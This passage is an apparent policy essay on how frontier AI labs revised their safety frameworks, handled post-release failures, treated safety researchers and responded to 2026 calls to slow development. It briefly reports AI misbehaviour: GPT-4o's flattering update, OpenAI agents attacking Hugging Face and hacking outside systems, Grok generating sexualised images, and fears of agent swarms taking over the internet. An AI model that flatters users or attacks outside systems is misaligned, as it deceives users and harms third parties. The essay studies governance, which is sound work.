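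The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for the new board. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the old directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. So the episode shows more about who controls the company than about how it handles safety tradeoffs. Altman was protected by staff and a main investor who could leave with him. A popular hired manager might have had the same protection, especially just before a share sale.

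The 2025 reorganisation gave the nonprofit's safety committee the power to halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. This power is narrower than the power to dismiss the chief executive, but it may be easier to use because stopping one model gives staff much less reason to leave. However, nearly all of the Foundation's directors still sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the reorganisation, calls this a structural conflict of interest. The Foundation will also receive extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives even the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed.

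### How the frameworks changed

Each of the five labs has revised its frontier safety framework since first publishing it. These were the most important changes:

| Company and date | Earlier rule | Revised rule | The race at the time | Company's reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Safeguards to match each dangerous ability | Stricter advice on security, partly addressed to the whole industry | The day before the general release of Gemini 2.0 | One company's safeguards do less good if others lack them |
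| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release only models rated medium risk or lower after safeguards | Release highly capable models with strong enough safeguards; may relax them if a rival releases a similar model without them | The day before the release of o3 | Clearer rules and sharper focus on severe harm |
| xAI, August 2025 | Draft, with a final version due by May | Numerical limits on some test results | Six weeks after Grok 4 | None for the delay |
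| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pause if safeguards fall behind | No general promise to pause; regular risk reports | OpenAI and Anthropic had released models on the same day that month | Competition and lack of regulation |
| Meta, April 2026 | Stop development if it can't reduce a critical risk | A broader framework that also covers loss of control | Trying to catch up with a new model, Muse Spark | More capable models bring more kinds of risk |

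Anthropic's policy changed the most. In the first version, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that its system of danger levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind.

In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six. It admitted it had finished one round three days late, and said more time would prevent rushed, less reliable tests. In March 2025 it added thresholds for dangerous abilities. On May 14 it narrowed a security requirement so that it no longer had to protect its models' weights from the most sophisticated thieves on its staff. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model subject to that requirement.

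Anthropic also kept a promise that had become costly when it made that release. The company couldn't rule out that Opus 4 would give real help to someone making a biological weapon, so it applied the stricter safeguards even though it hadn't established that the model needed them. These safeguards included extra security and filters that sometimes block harmless questions.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the general commitment to pause. Time reported that Anthropic now promises to delay only if its leaders believe both that it is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this version the most significant update so far. Four smaller revisions followed, ending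 in July with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which kept the same structure.

According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that it dropped the commitment because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In its own announcement, Anthropic also said that tests often couldn't determine whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that one company could hardly meet some of the strictest requirements alone. This last reason is also partly about competitors.

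### What Anthropic promised instead

In place of the pause, Anthropic promised regular reports on its models' risks. Mowshowitz had expected little from them, but he found that the August 2026 report revealed alarming information that the company didn't have to disclose.

An outside review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), exposed a weakness in that report, though. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

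The public report said that AI was making Anthropic's research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version made this claim with less certainty. Its central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators, which is 1.5% below two. The measurement is far too uncertain to confirm such a small gap.

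"Less than two" was the more convenient reading, as escalation would predict. But Anthropic shared its doubts with an outside evaluator who could publish the disagreement, and a company intent on explaining away a warning would be unlikely to do that.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI (2023) called its first Preparedness Framework a "living document", so it never promised to keep the rules unchanged. Fortune (2025) saw the April 2025 version as much weaker, reporting that OpenAI would now consider releasing models it judged to be high risk. Part of this change was only in how OpenAI scored risk. The old rating took safeguards into account, so a dangerous model with good safeguards could count as medium risk. Under the new version, OpenAI rates a model's abilities first and then judges whether the safeguards are good enough.

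The clause about rivals loosened OpenAI's commitments. It lets OpenAI lower its own requirements, even for the "critical" level of danger, if another developer releases a model with dangerous abilities and weaker safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to announce the change, conclude that it adds no meaningful risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions slow a race to the bottom but don't prevent one, because each lab could remain slightly stricter than its most careless competitor while all of them loosened their rules.

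OpenAI also stopped treating persuasion as a category of catastrophic risk and now handles it through its terms of service. One of its researchers had thought GPT-4o exceeded the limit for release in this category. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, rejects the argument that persuasion couldn't cause severe enough harm. Another outside reader, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomes new rules on misaligned models used inside the company. But the reader says the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

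The framework faced a difficult test in August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had a critical level of hacking ability (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). At that level, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI published its conclusion the day after reaching it. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, added monitoring of the model's reasoning and asked government agencies to help test it.

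Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was to halt further development of a critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused only some activities and said the new controls would allow development to continue safely. This may have satisfied the rule, since OpenAI had not confirmed that Astra was critical. OpenAI still responded quickly to an ambiguous warning, which is evidence against escalation.

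### The other three companies

Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision made its framework stricter in some respects. It added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale and extended safety reviews to some models that Google would use only internally. Meta also added risks to its list, but it did so as it moved away from publishing the weights of its best model, which gave it more ways to limit misuse after a release.

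xAI missed its own deadline by about three months. Its final framework aimed to keep Grok's rate of dishonest answers on one test below 50%, and xAI reported a rate of 43% for Grok 4. A limit that the current model already meets costs nothing to adopt, so it tells outsiders little about how xAI would behave if keeping a limit were expensive.

### Failures after release

Before OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update on April 25, 2025, some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly wrong. OpenAI went ahead because automated tests looked good and the users who tried the model liked it. The company later called this the wrong decision and said that it would test for flattery and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the numbers looked good.

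This looks like correction, because OpenAI admitted that its judgement had failed and changed the procedure responsible. The reversal was also easy, since the previous version was ready to replace the bad one. OpenAI faced a harder test in August, when it replaced GPT-4o entirely with GPT-5. Users attached to the old model protested, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. It did not retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026.

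xAI also reversed its failures but had more trouble preventing new ones. In May 2025 Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and promised to publish the instructions, check changes more carefully and monitor Grok around the clock. Less than two months later Grok praised Hitler. Its published instructions now told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it could support. xAI removed that line, apologised and blamed a code change that had been live for 16 hours. Musk said Grok had been too eager to please its users.

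Around the new year, X users got Grok to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, around 23,000 of which appeared to show children. On January 9 xAI restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, who could still make such images. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Britain's media regulator opened an investigation. Around January 14, xAI then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Musk accused critics of looking for an excuse for censorship.

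xAI's record looks more like escalation than OpenAI's does. Musk had promised a chatbot with fewer restrictions than its competitors, and xAI treated each failure as a separate fault without abandoning that plan. But he may simply value free expression more than his critics do, in which case he was following his principles and not defending a past decision. Nobody at xAI could overrule him either way, and the strongest correction came when governments intervened.

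### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on October 1, and the three published an open letter a week later, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on keeping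 AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety before its short-term interests.

Both accounts could be partly true, because someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. OpenAI did not publish what the three had shared or which rule they broke. It would help to know whether OpenAI has treated product staff as harshly for similar disclosures. Even if OpenAI is right, colleagues who aren't sure what they may disclose will probably share less with evaluators, and the researchers warn in their letter that this has already begun.

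In a similar dispute in April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of Sutskever and Leike's team, for an alleged leak. He said that he had shared a planning document with three outside researchers after removing sensitive parts, and that he was really fired over a memo he had sent the board about weak security. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal. The two disputed cases suggest that OpenAI and some of its safety staff disagree about what outsiders need to know, but they don't establish a pattern of punishing dissent.

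### Evaluators on the inside

Giving evaluators formal access could reduce how often individual employees have to make such judgements. When Anthropic gave METR's staff access to its internal systems in October 2026, it said it wanted outsiders to know nearly as much about its models as it does. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can redact confidential information. METR can disclose that Anthropic made redactions and say whether they affected METR's conclusions.

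In the first major report under these terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, from an exercise with four companies, stated that no redaction had removed information important to its conclusions, apart from the exceptions it noted. METR now has much deeper access, but readers have to take more of its reasoning on trust.

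A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic about the redactions in November. In her letter, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), Anthropic's head for Britain and Ireland, declined to provide the full report because the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify. She also confirmed METR's central finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

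A company would hide research methods that might help its competitors whether it feared a faster race or wanted to stay ahead, so the redactions can't show which motive matters more to Anthropic. Letting a regulator or parliamentary committee read the full report in confidence would allow more scrutiny without giving competitors the methods.

OpenAI announced its agreements with METR and three other assessors six weeks after the dismissals became public. The agreements include procedures for resolving disputes and interviewing employees, which might have clarified what Korbak was allowed to share. But because OpenAI can ask for delays, a report may come too late to inform the public about a release, though it can still help prepare for later models. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said access is not enough without expertise and tests that others can repeat, according to EconoTimes'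 *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

### Attachment, learning or competition

The timing of revisions is the best evidence that companies loosen safety limits when those limits start to restrict them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks seven times in total between October 2024 and February 2026, and four of the revisions came eight days or less before a major release. If a company released six major models a year at random times, a given revision would have about a 21% chance of falling within the two weeks before a release, and the chance of at least four out of seven doing so would be about 4%. But companies also have an innocent reason to revise a rule just before a launch, because they often notice that it is unclear only when they have to apply it.

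Not all of the revisions weakened the rules, contrary to what escalation alone would predict. The companies also added thresholds, reviews and reports. But the most important limits they removed or qualified could have stopped a model, and much of what they added was testing and disclosure, which rarely delay a launch for long.

Better knowledge explains some changes well. Anthropic had a practical reason to allow more time between rounds of tests, and Altman says OpenAI's early worry about publishing GPT-2's weights proved misplaced. Better knowledge is a weaker explanation for dropping the promise to pause, because a company could treat a model as dangerous when tests can't show whether it is, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.

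Competition is the best explanation for that decision, and it is the reason Anthropic gave. But the company already knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and those competitors partly followed its example by publishing their own frameworks. The revenue it risked by pausing had changed more, from hardly any in 2023 to billions of dollars a year by the end of 2025. As revenue grew, a manager responding to the market would have become less willing to pause, even with no attachment to an earlier plan.

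If Anthropic really dropped the promise because others didn't follow, it should restore the promise once its main competitors accept an equally strict limit that outsiders can check. A leader driven by escalation of commitment would be more likely to find a new reason to continue without it.

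## Whether AI leaders would slow down if their rivals did

Anthropic's main competitors have not accepted a strict limit that outsiders can check, so nobody can yet tell whether Anthropic would restore its promise to pause if they did. But in 2026 the heads of several frontier labs said they wanted to slow down together, and the conditions they attached are evidence of their motives.

A leader who hurries only because of the market would probably welcome a limit that binds every company. A leader who underrates the danger would probably see little need for one. A leader who mainly wants to beat a rival would probably favour a limit that hurts the rival more than their own company.

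### The pause of 2023

On March 22, 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute asked all labs in an open letter to stop training anything stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. Musk signed the letter. He had registered xAI as a company about two weeks earlier and launched it publicly that July.

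No lab announced a pause. Altman objected that the letter lacked technical detail, though he said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 at the time.

Musk would have given up almost nothing in a pause, because xAI had no model to stop training, and the pause would have held back OpenAI, whose leaders he had fallen out with. A rival would want that kind of limit. But Musk had warned about AI for years before he had a lab, and he later said he hadn't expected anyone to pause. If that is true, he neither gained nor sacrificed anything by signing, so his signature is weak evidence of his motives.

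### The calls of 2026

In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* on July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. On September 9, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over its conduct.

Three days later Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

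His plan had three steps. Each lab would let outside evaluators work inside it, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes three kinds of international agreement he had in mind. He thought a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to reach, shared tests before release would be harder, and a limit on how fast AI improves itself would be the hardest.

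Within a day, Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed Dario Amodei's essay urging slower AI development. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026). Altman promised to admit evaluators too. He said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules before addressing safety.

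ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) quotes a post that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, wrote a few days before Amodei's essay. Lehane supported mandatory national safety requirements and international work on when development "should slow or stop". Altman later wrote that no amount of American competitive pressure "should justify recklessness".

Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown. ABC News describes his view of AI's future as more optimistic, so he may see less danger. Meta was also trying to catch up, and a limit that kept the labs in their current order would have left it behind. However, he had accepted a similar bargain a few weeks earlier, when Meta agreed to tighter limits on teenagers' use of its apps if competitors adopted similar ones. Meta was facing trial at the time, but it was under no comparable pressure to slow its AI research.

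Personal rivalry doesn't seem to have prevented agreement. Altman and Amodei had quarrelled in public that February, and Musk had lost a lawsuit against Altman in May, yet the three endorsed much the same plan. Agreeing in a social media post is easy, though, and doesn't show that any of them would let a rival get ahead.

### An accord without a speed limit

The Trump administration preferred self-regulation. On September 29, the president and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia.

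Under the accord, each company should have four layers of control: monitoring of its models' abilities and alignment, an internal team that checks that this monitoring works, an independent auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the results and makes sure any problems get fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding".

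Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because it audits safety but leaves each lab free to choose its speed. A lab that speeds up still improves its chance of winning the prize by as much as before. In Gan's model, labs even give up some of the extra safety to go faster. The table shows what happens when every lab devotes more of its computing power to safety research.

| Computing power each lab spends on safety | What racing labs then spend on capability | Chance of catastrophe when racing | Chance under a common speed rule |
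| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 6% |
| 10% | 59% | 68% | 5% |
| 25% | 75% | 54% | 4% |

Racing labs can raise both shares by taking computing power from their customers. If audits instead made each hour of safety research more productive, labs would again speed up, and the faster race would cancel 26% to 34% of the gain in safety.

Supporters of the accord can also cite these results. Raising safety research from 5% to 25% at all three labs lowers the chance of catastrophe by 21 percentage points, slightly more than the 18-point reduction when one lab almost stops its capability research and the others respond in their own interest. But the accord doesn't require any particular amount of safety research, so nobody knows whether it will lead to such an increase.

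Audits might also slow labs in a way the model leaves out, by delaying a launch when an auditor finds a serious fault and the board insists on fixing it first. A later speed limit would also need inspectors, because in Gan's model a lab still improves its odds by secretly breaking a common rule. Amodei likewise considers evaluators inside the labs the key to verifying any promise about pace. The accord is only a partial step toward this, since it doesn't require companies to publish their auditors' findings.

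Zuckerberg defended the accord as a way to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. He signed an accord with weak terms, and Meta probably would not have joined one that limited speed. A limit that leaves out one major lab gives the others a reason to break it.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". There was less progress toward the agreement with China that Amodei hoped for. The US and Chinese governments planned a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026) reports that Trump opposed broader cooperation.

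### What Amodei added in November

On November 30, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published a second essay. It proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the labs, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for frontier AI in general. He still rejected a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

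Amodei also announced steps that Anthropic was taking alone. It had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would wait longer if its safeguards weren't ready. After training a model that "advances the frontier", it would wait 14 days before using the model to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei himself recommended waiting 60 to 90 days.

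This difference matters a lot if new models arrive often. If a lab finishes one every 120 days, a 14-day wait leaves each model 106 days to help with research before its successor arrives, and a wait of 60 to 90 days leaves only 30 to 60. Anthropic's version therefore cuts that time by about an eighth, while the version Amodei wants for everyone would cut it by between half and three-quarters. He said the 14-day wait might get longer.

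One would expect this kind of gap from a leader who wants to slow down but fears losing ground. Anthropic had already explained why it wouldn't stop alone. In a remark quoted in Stephen Downes's commentary on Amodei's September essay, Anthropic said a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider public deliberation the company thought was missing.

| Leader | Offered to do alone | Only with other companies | Only through law or treaty |
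| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei | Evaluators inside the company, a 14-day wait, a training delay of at least six weeks | Common standards and limits on the rate of progress | A 60- to 90-day wait, government power to block risky training or releases, agreements with China |
| Altman | Evaluators inside the company, a later stock market listing | A slower pace and shared standards | National safety requirements, international rules on when to slow or stop |
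| Musk | No commitment reported | Backed Amodei's call | No commitment reported |
| Hassabis | No commitment reported | Backed the direction, with details to settle | Strict limits, which his company requested by December |
| Zuckerberg | No commitment reported | The accord's audits, but no coordinated slowdown | No commitment reported |

The last two columns are hard to separate, because competitors who agree to slow down together may break competition law. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would need government support for this reason. A leader may therefore ask for a law because the companies can't legally make the agreement themselves.

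### What the companies did next

OpenAI held its annual developer conference on the day of the accord and announced products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant. During Altman's speech, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Altman said that OpenAI would not list its shares until it could "make confident safety decisions". But Basu notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Raising that much privately would let OpenAI delay a listing without slowing its research.

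Anthropic went ahead with its listing. In its leaked prospectus, it described a path to a value above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Its $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases would make a long slowdown expensive.

New models continued to appear, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz reviewed in November. That month Musk predicted that his next major model, Grok 5, would pass Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months, according to the International Business Times UK. He had endorsed slowing down only two months earlier. The two positions are compatible if he wanted everyone to slow down but expected nobody to, which is also how he explained signing the 2023 letter.

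By the end of November, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed full internal use of one. It moved staff to security work, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times. The company said no incident had prompted the training delay.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. By a rough estimate from Gan's formula, arriving six weeks late would reduce a racing lab's expected value by a little under 4% if the delay carried through to all later models. That is a real but bearable sacrifice for a company of Anthropic's size. Investors showed no obvious alarm, and the shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement,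 though other news could have moved them.

### Restraint, or protection for a lead?

According to Hallas's *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (2026), Sacks had called the September alarm a political ploy and suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". No published evidence supports that suggestion. After the November essay, he accused Amodei of regulatory capture, meaning shaping rules to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. When Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day, VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) concluded instead that the companies trust neither themselves nor each other in an unregulated race. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) replied that the companies may just want to secure their position and block newcomers.

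Karpf points out that Anthropic was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion as it prepared to go public. A company in the lead has an obvious reason to want the race to slow down.

How much a limit on speed benefits the leading lab depends on what happens to its lead. Suppose a prize is worth 100, the leader would win it 70% of the time, and racing carries a 10% chance of a disaster that leaves both labs with nothing. The limit removes that risk.

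| | Leading lab expects | Following lab expects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Race | 63 | 27 |
| Limit that preserves the lead | 70 | 30 |
| Limit that lets the follower draw level | 50 | 50 |

Both labs gain from a limit that preserves the lead, so a selfish leader would support it as readily as a frightened one. The two should respond differently to a limit that draws the labs level. A leader who thinks only of the prize should refuse it, because racing is worth 63 points and drawing level is worth 50. A leader who also counts the harm to everyone else should accept it once that harm exceeds 130 points, because a 10% chance of that harm then outweighs the 13 points gained by racing.

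Amodei's proposals include limits of both kinds. Audits and risk assessments take up a smaller share of a large company's revenue. Spending $50 million on compliance would use 0.06% of Anthropic's annual revenue of about $81 billion, but 5% for a competitor with $1 billion in revenue. He also wants the United States to keep restricting exports to China while it negotiates, which would help American labs stay ahead.

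The waiting period is harder to explain as self-protection, because the lab whose new models are most useful for research loses the most from it. If a law applied it only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own rule does, the leading lab would have to wait while the others caught up. A law that made every lab wait equally would narrow the leader's advantage less.

Companies' private lobbying is a further check on what they say in public. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress, and it would have overridden some state laws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill* (2026). Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws. In November, Amodei argued that federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than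 a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. The change could show that the company listens to criticism, or that it sought weaker rules until its bill became public. The bill text it supports next will be better evidence of what it wants than either essay.

The leaders risk little by asking for laws now, because Washington is unlikely to pass them soon. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to regulate AI in September, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says the November proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

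Competitors' moves would better test whether a leader's restraint depends on what rivals do. If OpenAI and Google adopted a waiting period that evaluators could check, and Amodei's restraint really depends on theirs, he should lengthen Anthropic's 14-day wait towards the 60 to 90 days he recommends. If he kept it at 14 days, competition would no longer be much of an excuse. Altman, Musk and Hassabis already face a similar test of whether they will follow Anthropic, which has taken a first step in a direction they have said they agree with.

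Anthropic's planned January start will provide an earlier but weaker test. The company has said it will wait longer if its safeguards aren't ready, and METR's staff inside the company may be able to see whether they are. Starting on time with weak safeguards just after a competitor's launch would suggest that the competitor mattered more than the safeguards. Delaying further while competitors gained ground would hurt Anthropic's competitive position, so it would be stronger evidence of restraint than anything the company has announced.
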